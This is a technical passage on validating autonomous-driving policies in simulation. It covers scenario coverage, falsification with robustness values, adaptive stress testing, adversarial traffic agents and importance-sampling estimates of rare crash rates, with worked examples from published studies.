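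Testing one value per bin assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from one value to the next. Betschinske and colleagues report that this does not hold in general. Several runs per bin are safer, and ten random runs in this bin would reveal the problem 96% of the time. But they also multiply the number of simulations, which is already too high. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* finds that replacing distance-based road testing would take about ten times as many scenarios as developers can feasibly simulate.

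A list can also omit a condition. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, which a European engineer might easily leave out. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence, and they found no specific threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough.

An older objection to the whole approach comes from the computer scientists Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor. In 1990, they examined *partition testing*, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into blocks and tests each block. They argued that it is often little better than random testing at finding failures, and that passing the tests in every block gives little reason for confidence.

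Testing one scenario from each bin is more likely to find a failure than random sampling only if failures cluster in some bins, and the tester does not know in advance whether they do. Suppose 100 bins each contain 1% of real use, and the policy fails in 1% of all scenarios. One tester runs one scenario chosen at random from each bin, and another runs 100 chosen at random from all real use. If the failures are spread evenly over the bins, both testers have a 63% chance of finding one. If the failures fill a single bin, the first tester is certain to find one, while the second still has a 63% chance.

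Using bins can even make a test less likely to find failures. Suppose one bin contains 90% of real use and all the failures, which occur in 1% of its runs, and a second bin contains the other 10% of use. A hundred runs drawn at random from real use have a 60% chance of finding a failure. If the tester gives each bin 50 runs, the chance falls to 39%.

Hauer and colleagues accept the argument for tests meant to reveal failures. They write that unless the tester has a hypothesis about where failures lie, nobody can show that random testing is worse in general, which "questions the very effort of defining the partition". They propose looking for extreme cases within each scenario type. Replaying recorded drives has the same problem, since Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt show that it is generally equivalent to random testing.

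However, the comparison assumes the random tester can draw from real use. The developer in the running case can only draw from highway-v0, which has no trucks or on-ramps. The developer can see both omissions in the coverage table before running anything, which is a good reason to measure coverage even though the percentage does not limit the risk.

The table also shows how much work each improvement would take. Varying the number of lanes and the traffic density, which are settings in highway-env, would raise coverage from 8 to 12 of the 20 bins. The merging and exit environments would add two more. Curved motorways, trucks, slow reactions and forced lane changes would take some programming and bring the total to 18. The last two bins are "wet" and "night". A simulator without tyre grip cannot represent a wet road, and darkness does not affect a policy that receives exact positions, so a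 script that labelled episodes "wet" or "night" would add conditions that were requested but not simulated. The developer could move to a more detailed simulator for these two bins, or limit the stated ODD to dry roads in daylight.

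## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

A developer can cover a bin and still miss the crashes inside it, as the braking example showed. *Falsification* is a search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety rule. Unlike random testing, it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. If a policy crashes in one in 100,000 episodes, 1,000 random episodes have about a 1% chance of including a crash.

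The developer first writes the rule and turns it into a number, then decides what the search may change and within what limits. After the search, the developer sorts the failures and reproduces them.

### Turning a safety rule into a number

A program can check a rule like "the gap to the car ahead always stays above 5 metres", but not one as vague as "drive safely". Engineers often write checkable rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

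The *robustness value* is the margin by which a run satisfied or broke the rule. For the 5-metre rule, the program subtracts 5 from the gap at every moment and keeps the smallest result. A run whose smallest gap is 7 metres gets +2, and one whose smallest gap is 4 metres gets −1.

Pass-or-fail results can't guide the search until a run fails. Runs with smallest gaps of 40 and 5.5 metres both pass, but their values of +35 and +0.5 show that the second came much closer to failing. The search should therefore try more scenarios like the second.

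When a run must satisfy two rules, its value is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose the developer also forbids lane changes that make the car behind brake harder than 3 m/s². A run with a smallest gap of 7 metres and forced braking of up to 2.5 m/s² scores +2 on the gap rule and +0.5 on the braking rule, so its value is +0.5. Taking the smaller margin compares metres with m/s², so the choice of units affects which rule decides the value. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention scaling the variables as a remedy. For example, dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 for the gap and about 0.17 for the braking.

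The value also reflects only the worst moment of a run, so a run that drops to 4 metres for a tenth of a second gets −1, the same as one that stays at 4 metres for half a minute.

### Choosing what the search may change

A search can control the starting positions, the other drivers, the grip of the road or the tested car's sensor errors. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), for example, describes a search that controls the pedestrians at a crosswalk and the sensor errors of an approaching car.

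Without limits, the search will find crashes that are weak evidence about the policy, because another car can always drive into the tested one. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained an adversarial car to disturb policies that drive from camera images. The adversarial car learned to steer off the road most of the time while crossing an intersection. A policy that crashes when it sees this has a real weakness, but we learn little from the crash about how the policy handles ordinary drivers.

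The simplest limits are a maximum speed and maximum rates of acceleration and braking. A developer can also start every scenario from a position where the tested car can avoid a crash. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start the tested car at or beyond a safe distance from the car ahead, assuming that both can brake at 10 m/s² and that the tested car reacts in 0.3 seconds. If the tested car is travelling at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s, that distance is 34 metres. If the tested car started 15 metres behind at those speeds and the car ahead braked fully, no policy could prevent a crash.

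### How the search chooses the next run

If each of eight cars can take any of five actions at each of 40 decisions, there are 5³²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Search methods differ in how they use earlier runs.

Random sampling chooses scenarios without using the results of earlier tests. It works well when failures are common or the simulator is very fast, and it is a baseline for every other method, one that can be hard to beat. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which reinforcement learning had outperformed random testing, and did not confirm the result. A redesigned version of the reinforcement learning method, which used deep neural networks, did outperform random testing.

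*Bayesian optimisation* builds a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of scenarios it has not run, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs a scenario with a low predicted value or a high uncertainty. The method suits slow simulators and scenarios with few parameters, such as the gap, speed and timing of a cut-in. The usual models become impractical with many parameters or many runs.

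*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scenarios, combines those with the lowest values and makes random changes. For example, it might combine the cut-in from one scenario with the hard braking from another. It can handle very large search spaces and parameters of different kinds, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst case.

*Cross-entropy search* starts with a probability distribution over scenarios. It might draw 500 scenarios, keep the 50 with the lowest robustness values, fit the distribution to those 50 and draw again. If cut-in gaps are first drawn evenly from 10 to 50 metres and the worst 50 runs have an average gap of 14 metres, the next round will concentrate around 14. The method needs a graded value to rank the runs, and a simple distribution may settle on one dangerous region and miss another.

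*Tree search* builds a scenario one step at a time. It returns to promising beginnings to try different continuations, and uses some runs to explore branches it has rarely visited. The method suits long sequences of decisions, provided the simulator can replay a beginning exactly.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an opponent that observes the traffic and chooses the next disturbance. The opponent can react to the tested car, which helps in long episodes and when the simulator has its own randomness. But training can take many runs and depends heavily on its settings.

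### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They explain the preference for likely failures with a driving example. An oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, so engineers learn little from finding such a crash.

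The method needs a probability for every disturbance. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) use a simple set of probabilities for another driver's behavior. In each 0.18-second step, the driver has a 97.6% chance of behaving normally, a 1% chance of slowing moderately and a 0.1% chance of slowing strongly. The remaining probability covers speeding up and changing the turn signal or the intended turn.

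Suppose one crash takes ten steps, with moderate slowing in two and normal driving in eight. Its probability is 0.01² × 0.976⁸, or about 8 in 100,000. A second crash needs strong slowing in two steps and is 100 times less likely, so AST should return the first.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas these probabilities multiply. AST therefore uses their logarithms, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the search receives:

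- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each step
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not

The first crash scores −9.4 from its probabilities and the second −14.0. A run with no disturbances that ends 3 metres from a collision scores about −3.2, so without a large enough bonus for failures, the search would rank it above both crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by penalising a run that ends without a failure by 10,000 plus 1,000 times the remaining distance.

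AST does not need access to the simulator's internal state. In one version by Lee and colleagues, the search chooses a random seed for each step, and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. Replaying the list of seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

Which failures count as likely depends on the probabilities that someone supplies. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer chose theirs without traffic data and write that the probabilities should come from real driving data. They also point out that a search for the single most likely failure may not explore the range of possible failures.

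### No collisions in ten hours, then 11,227

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) shows how much a search for failures can add to ordinary tests. It compares two neural networks that follow a car on a straight highway and aim to stay two seconds behind it. One learned by imitating examples of driving, the other by reinforcement learning.

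In earlier tests, each network had driven for ten simulated hours behind a car performing hand-made manoeuvres, including emergency ones. Neither network had a collision, and the imitation network kept the larger margins. Kuutti and colleagues then trained an adversary to drive the car in front, rewarding it more when the time gap to the car behind was smaller. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², as in the hand-made tests, and it could not tamper with the networks' inputs. For each network, the researchers did five training runs of 2,500 episodes in each of four speed ranges. That makes 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, or at most about 8,300 simulated hours.

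| | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions in 10 hours of hand-made tests | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap in those tests | 23.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Smallest time gap in those tests | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
| Collisions in 50,000 adversarial episodes | 11,227 | 16 |

The imitation network seemed safer in the hand-made tests, but the search reversed the ranking. The collisions also revealed the network's flaw, which was that when it was more than two seconds behind, it accelerated to catch up even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait for the network to accelerate and then brake as hard as it could.

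The hand-made tests had allowed a higher top speed, 40 m/s. They missed the flaw because they did not contain the sequence of accelerating and braking that exposes it.

The comparison favors the adversarial search, which ran for several hundred times as many hours as the hand-made tests. Within the networks' training range of 17 to 30 m/s, the search took an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours, to produce a first collision with the imitation network. Ten hours of adversarial search would probably have found no collisions either. The reversed ranking is stronger evidence, because both networks faced the same number of adversarial episodes.

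The limits on the adversary affected the result too. All 16 collisions involving the reinforcement-learning network occurred when the car in front could reach 35 m/s, which was beyond the training range. When that car was limited to 30 m/s, the search found no collisions in 25,000 episodes.

### Learning from earlier versions of the policy

Some failures are so rare that a search has almost nothing to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Each episode ended only in "fell" or "did not fall", so the search had no robustness value to follow. They note that cross-entropy search would need far more than 300,000 episodes here.

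Their solution was to use data from earlier in training, when the policy was worse and fell more often. A neural network learned from those falls to predict which starting positions were dangerous. For each test, the program then drew many random starting positions and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. They used the same method on a simulated racing car, where a failure was hitting a wall:

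| Typical search for one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 6 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues report median speed-ups of 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid, measured in episodes. If we include the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times for the humanoid.

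The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the predictor may select the wrong scenarios to test. Rerunning only the starting positions that caused failures in training is riskier still. In one humanoid case, the policy passed from all of those positions but failed from others.

### A stress test in highway-env

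Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, ran the experiment closest to the running case. They trained a lane-change policy with DQN in highway-env, on three lanes with 40 other vehicles. They then used a tree search to control the eight vehicles nearest the tested car, giving each vehicle one of the simulator's five actions at every step.

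They had no good probabilities for these combined actions, so they replaced AST's likelihood term. People labelled traffic situations as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The reward was higher for situations the network classified as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this search with one that used only the distance, and judged the failures by the safe-distance rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. From one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe time steps in a failure rose from 21% with the distance-only search to 32% with this one. In one failure, the tested car followed too closely at high speed and cut in front of other cars.

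This is direct evidence that a policy from the developer's own simulator can crash once the surrounding cars stop following the IDM and MOBIL driver models. But the new reward has no term for how likely the other drivers' actions are. A failure is more informative when the tested car behaves more dangerously, but even then the surrounding traffic may be unrealistic.

### A commercial truck planner in 2026

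The driving studies above used small networks or simple driver models, and it was unclear whether the methods would work on stronger systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a project with the company Torc Robotics. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. The search could change only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The typical lengthwise error was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres when it was 50 metres away.

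They compared random errors, AST and *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS), a method published in 2025. DiFS starts with random error sequences and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It trains a generative neural network on those, uses the network to produce new sequences, and repeats the process. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the final test:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
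| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 300 | 9 runs |

An IDM driver crashed in 40.1% of random runs when it replaced the planner. Many earlier studies used IDM drivers, so their success at finding failures is weak evidence that the same methods would find failures in a planner this reliable.

The 94.6% measures how well AST had learned to cause crashes, and it is not a crash rate for the truck. Estimating a crash rate from a search requires correcting for how the search chose its runs. DiFS found fewer collisions than AST, but they were more plausible and more varied than AST's, which all followed a similar pattern. AST's collisions needed much less likely errors, with an average log probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS, where every drop of 2.3 means ten times less likely.

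### Sorting and reproducing the failures

Before counting failures, the developer should remove those that the simulator caused. More than half of the apparent dangers in the TeraSim events that Cui and colleagues examined were artefacts of the simulation.

The next check is whether the tested truck could have avoided the crash. Warner and colleagues calculate how hard it would have had to brake, and treat anything above 7 m/s² as physically impossible. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the required braking is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 5 metres requires 10 m/s², which exceeds the limit, while a gap of 10 metres requires 5 m/s². By their measure, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault.

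A crash that is unavoidable in the last second may still be the policy's fault, because a policy that tailgates creates situations in which no amount of braking can prevent a crash. Corso, Du and colleagues therefore look at the whole run. At a simulated crosswalk, ordinary AST mostly found collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. They changed the reward to favour runs in which the car broke the safe-distance rules. The car then broke those rules at some point in every collision they found, and in most collisions it broke them for more than a quarter of the time steps.

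Another check is to replay the scenario with a different driving policy. If a cautious baseline policy avoids crashing when the starting situation and the other drivers' behaviour are the same, the crash was avoidable. Lee and colleagues extend AST to search for cases where one system fails and a second does not. The same search can compare a new version of the software with the old one.

Many of the remaining failures may be repeats of one another. The imitation network's 11,227 collisions include repeats of the same faults, and Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on one way of causing a crash. Different runs settled on different ways, which is a good reason to restart a search several times. Corso, Du and colleagues instead add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones.

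After the search, Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST failures using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a data set. The lengthwise errors fell into three groups. A typical error sequence from each group again caused a collision in every scenario they tried, so engineers could study a few patterns instead of 300 recordings.

To reproduce a failure, the developer should save the software version, the settings and all the random seeds. Changing the scenario slightly helps show whether the failure persists. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, their trained AST opponent caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. A crash that disappears after a tiny change may depend on a rare coincidence, but it still breaks the rule. Removing disturbances one at a time shows which ones matter. Before one crash, AST had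 pushed the truck's estimate to the right, although a push to the left was enough to cause the crash.

Developers can also train the policy on the failures they find. Wang, Nair and Althoff found that this reduced safety violations in test scenarios, and Sharif and Marijan found fewer collisions afterward. As with the earlier tests, developers need to search again after retraining.

### When the search finds nothing

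One valid failure refutes a claim that a policy never crashes under the tested conditions. But as Lee and colleagues note, a search that finds none generally cannot prove that failures are absent. The rule of three does not apply to such a search, because it did not draw its runs at random from actual use.

The search may have been too short. In one of Kuutti and colleagues' speed ranges, 17 to 35 m/s, the first collision with the reinforcement-learning network came at episode 2,451 of 2,500 on average. If they had stopped at 2,000 episodes, they would have reported no collisions for that range.

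The search may also have had the wrong settings. Warner and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much the AST opponent changes after each update. Against the same truck planner, over 300 episodes, AST caused a collision in 96% of runs at a learning rate of 0.0003 but in only 3% at 0.001. A developer who tried only the second setting could easily have concluded that the planner was much harder to break.

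Developers can check the search by running it on a policy with a known weakness. The developer of the lane-change policy could use a version from earlier in training. If the search cannot break that version, its failure to break the final one is little evidence of safety. If it breaks the earlier version within 200 runs and finds no failures in the final version after 20,000, the evidence is stronger, although the final policy may have a different weakness.

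Anyone who reports an unsuccessful search should include:

- the safety rule and the lowest robustness value found
- what the search could change, and within what limits
- the method, its settings and how the developer chose them
- the number of runs, including those used to train the search, and the number of restarts
- the result of random testing with the same number of runs
- the result on a policy with a known weakness
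- how evenly the runs covered the permitted scenarios

The lowest robustness value is especially useful because it shows how close the policy came to a violation. With the 5-metre rule, a minimum of +12 suggests that the policy kept a wide margin in every scenario tested. If the minimum is +0.1, the policy came within 10 centimetres of a violation, and the developer should continue the search from that scenario.

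For the lane-change policy, a reasonable first search would control the eight nearest cars, limit their braking to 6 m/s² and start every run with enough room to stop. It should also let them brake late, force their way into a lane, or approach fast from behind in the next lane, where the policy receives little information.

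## Estimating how often rare failures occur

The failures a search finds don't show how often the system fails, because the search chose the scenarios. That is why the truck planner crashed in most runs under one search method and in very few under another. A search that found one very rare situation 300 times could produce far more crashes than a search that found three situations that happen every day. Corso and colleagues therefore treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding failures, and consider it important for acceptance and certification.

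### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest estimate comes from drawing n scenarios from the operational distribution and dividing the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the typical error as a share of p is

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

When failures are rare, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 10 million runs, or nearly 13 years of simulated driving in 40-second episodes. About 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but this gives only an upper limit rather than an estimate.

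### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur naturally, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose very close cut-ins make up 1 in 1,000 motorway scenarios, and the policy crashes in 1 in 100 of these cut-ins and in no other scenario. Its failure probability is then 1 in 100,000.

The developer now puts a close cut-in into half of all runs, which is 500 times its natural share, so each crash must count as 1/500 of a crash, or 0.002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 contain a close cut-in and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling needs 500 times as many runs for the same precision.

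The general rule follows from one line of algebra. Let P(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, q(x) the probability with which the developer samples it, and fail(x) equal 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ P(x) × fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each failure weighted by P(x) / q(x). The result is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every scenario in which a failure can occur.

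Long runs make the weights uneven, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a driver naturally brakes hard in 1 in 1,000 steps and the sampler raises this to 1 in 10. A step with hard braking then has a weight of 0.01, and a step without it 1.11. Over 40 steps, a run with no hard braking has a weight of 65, a run with one such step 0.59, and a run with two 0.005. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of this unevenness by making only sparse changes to natural traffic, so each unchanged step has a weight of exactly 1.

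### The cross-entropy method and splitting

Importance sampling works well only with a good sampling distribution. The *cross-entropy method* finds one over several rounds, like the cross-entropy search described earlier, but also uses importance weights.

Suppose the closing speed between the tested car and a car cutting in follows a bell curve around 0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s. The policy crashes whenever the closing speed exceeds 17 m/s, which happens in about 1 in 94,000 cut-ins. The program draws 1,000 speeds and keeps the highest 100, which average about 7 m/s. It draws the next 1,000 around 7 m/s and again keeps the highest 100, all above 12 m/s. Their average is about 13 m/s when each speed is weighted by its natural probability divided by its sampling probability. In the third round, drawn around 13 m/s, some runs crash, and the weighted average speed of those runs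 is about 18 m/s.

The program then draws a final batch around 18 m/s, and more than half of those runs crash. A crash at exactly 18 m/s has a weight of 0.00004. About 500 final runs give a relative standard error of 10%, so the whole procedure takes about 3,500 runs instead of more than 9 million.

*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one form, subset simulation, as a way to turn one difficult estimate into a series of easier ones. In the same example, 10% of closing speeds exceed 5.1 m/s, 10% of those exceed 9.3 m/s, and the next two 10% stages reach 12.4 and 14.9 m/s. Of the speeds above 14.9 m/s, 10.7% exceed 17 m/s. Multiplying the five shares again gives about 1 in 94,000.

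At each stage, the program keeps the runs above the threshold and makes slightly altered copies of them. It rejects copies that fall below the threshold. It also rejects enough of the unlikely copies to keep the rest in their natural proportions, so the failures need no weights. If all the runs in a stage were independent, about 22,000 runs in total would give a relative standard error of 10%, but more are needed because the copies resemble one another. Splitting is slower than the cross-entropy method in this easy example, but the developer does not have to choose a shape for the sampling distribution.

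### An estimate that is ten times too low

Suppose a policy's true failure rate in natural driving is 10 crashes per million scenarios. Of those 10 crashes, 1 happens after a truck cuts in closely and 9 happen when a fast car approaches from behind. The developer's search found only the truck crashes.

In one hypothetical case, a truck cuts in closely in 1 of every 10,000 natural scenarios, and the policy crashes in 1 of every 100 of those. The developer runs 20,000 simulations, half with these cut-ins and half drawn from the remaining traffic. About 100 truck crashes occur. Each gets a weight of 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is 1 crash per million scenarios, with a relative standard error of 10%. But crashes from behind occur in another 9 per million scenarios, and the 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 9% chance of including one. In the other 91% of tests, the developer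 reports a rate of 1 per million, give or take 0.2, and cannot tell from the data that the true rate is 10 per million.

The method is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. When a crash from behind does occur, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 per million. But a developer who runs the test once will probably get an underestimate. If the sampler drew no ordinary runs at all, the method would be biased.

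Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that when a sampler is centred on only one of two failure regions, its true relative error can grow exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the runs can still look acceptable. In a two-variable example with two failure regions, a simple cross-entropy sampler found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two bell curves did well, but a developer would have to suspect that there are two regions to choose two curves.

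One precaution is to build the sampler from failures found by several independent searches. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of sampling distributions that adapts during the test, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Running the sampler on an earlier version of the policy is also a useful check, as it is for a failure search, because that version fails often enough for plain sampling to confirm the estimate.

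### What an efficiency certificate guarantees

Arief, Huang and colleagues describe a stronger protection, which they call an *efficiency certificate*. It guarantees that an estimate reaches a chosen relative error with a chosen confidence, and that the number of runs needed grows only polynomially in log(1/p). When p falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, log(1/p) doubles, whereas plain sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs.

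If the inputs follow a bell curve, importance sampling can qualify for this certificate by covering every *dominating point*, which is roughly the most likely failure in each failure region. For a black-box system, nobody knows these points in advance, so the paper's method, Deep-PrAE, offers a relaxed certificate for an upper bound. At a chosen confidence level, the estimate is at most a chosen percentage below the true failure rate, but it may be far above that rate.

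Deep-PrAE first trains a neural network on a batch of runs to separate failures from passes. It then adjusts the network's threshold until the network labels a scenario safe only if the system passed one at least as extreme in every variable. Every other scenario counts as a failure. An optimiser finds all the dominating points of this enlarged failure region, and the sampler draws scenarios around each one.

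The guarantee requires failures to be *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that making any variable in a failing scenario more extreme must not prevent the failure. This is plausible for closing speed in a single cut-in, but doubtful for the imitation-learning network that crashed when the car in front pulled away and then braked, because harder braking at the start might have stopped the network from speeding up. The theory also requires a known distribution of inputs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it from bell curves to other distributions in which extreme values are very rare, but the developer must still know the distribution and be able to change it.

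A successor gives up the guarantee to get closer to the true rate. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, use the network's failure region without enlarging it, and call the method Deep IS. They tested a simple driving controller with one car cutting in ahead and another following behind, where the crash probability was about 2 in 100,000:

| Method | Runs for a 20% relative error | Estimate divided by baseline |
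| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 431,210 | 1 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 |
| Upper bound refined in rounds | 40,231 | 2.49 |

The close estimate saved little more than half the runs. The 1.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because the baseline is imprecise. It came from a million plain runs, which would contain only about 20 crashes at this rate and have a relative standard error of about 22%.

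In a test of a traffic-sign classifier, Deep IS needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The optimiser took 72 hours to find 100 dominating points, and the researchers stopped it although many more remained, so the test did not meet the theory's requirement to cover all of them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead seeks to guarantee, with a stated confidence, a limit on the estimator's error for a finite number of samples.

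### Dense reinforcement learning and what followed it

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to continuous traffic. The simulated cars drive according to probabilities learned from recorded driving in Michigan. When a crash becomes possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous car makes an adversarial manoeuvre, while all the other cars keep driving naturally.

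Training such a network is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes from training the moments at which no action would noticeably change the crash risk. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. The same network trained on all the steps made no progress.

On 400 metres of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 episodes in the adversarial traffic and in 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. The unweighted figure was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted crash rates agreed with those from 234 million natural episodes. The number of tests for an estimate accurate to within about 30% fell sharply:

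| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |

The largest speed-up was in the track tests, where the researchers replaced their data-based drivers with a simpler traffic model based on randomised versions of IDM and MOBIL.

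They also encountered a version of the silent error. The network's reward favoured estimates with little spread, so when the network collected its own training data, it could earn that reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, which made the estimate too low. They solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that chose the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

In October 2026, members of the same group published a fuller assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their simulated drivers make human errors. At each time step, a driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust these probabilities in rounds, by at most a factor of two each time, until the simulated crash types match recorded ones.

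*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this traffic to test Autoware Universe in the simulator TeraSim, on a copy of the Mcity test site in Michigan. About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier test in TeraSim had given 4.16.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic, because the researchers had tuned it to crash statistics. They had no real data on density, speeds or waiting times to compare it with. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate of its crash rate leaves out perception errors. Even so, that estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for Autoware to be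 as safe as a human driver. For a system with a crash rate close to the human one, a much smaller error could reverse the comparison.

The test may also miss failures specific to automated systems. The method identifies the dangerous car by estimating how likely a human-like driver would be to crash in the tested car's place. If a situation is easy for people but confuses the software, the method may estimate a low risk and leave that situation at its natural frequency, like the crashes from behind in the two-failure example.

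### Changing the traffic model

Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the crash rate in their model of natural traffic. Any error in that model carries over to the estimate.

A developer can often test the effect of a wrong frequency assumption by recalculating the weights, without running new simulations. Suppose close cut-ins make up 3 in 1,000 scenarios instead of 1. The weight of each crash rises from 0.002 to 0.006, and the estimate rises to 3 in 100,000. Errors grow faster when a crash requires several unlikely actions. If hard braking is twice as common as the model assumed and a crash requires three separate instances, the crash rate is about eight times as high.

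The developer should repeat this for every plausible change, such as more short gaps or less attentive drivers, check each time how evenly the weight is spread across the crashes, and report the range of results. If one of 100 crashes carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the estimate is about as precise as one based on four crashes. In that case, the developer needs new runs with a sampler designed for the changed model.

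New runs are also needed for behaviour that the old sampler never produced. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which presents a traffic model that reproduces real crash statistics, warns that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle. Reweighting the old runs cannot show what happens if drivers cut in more boldly because they expect the automated car to brake.

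Sometimes the probabilities deliberately describe a worst case. Warner and colleagues based their position errors on a limit that the truck's sensors must meet, not on measurements of a real sensor. A failure rate calculated from those errors would apply to a sensor that only just meets the limit. They expect a better sensor to be at least as safe.

The developer of the lane-change policy cannot yet use any of these methods on the forced cut-ins from the failure search. The drivers in highway-env follow fixed rules, so a manoeuvre that breaks those rules has a natural probability of zero. Every crash that depends on such a manoeuvre would get a weight of zero, so the estimated failure rate would be zero however many of these crashes the search found. The developer first needs a traffic model, fitted to recordings such as highD, that gives these manoeuvres realistic probabilities.

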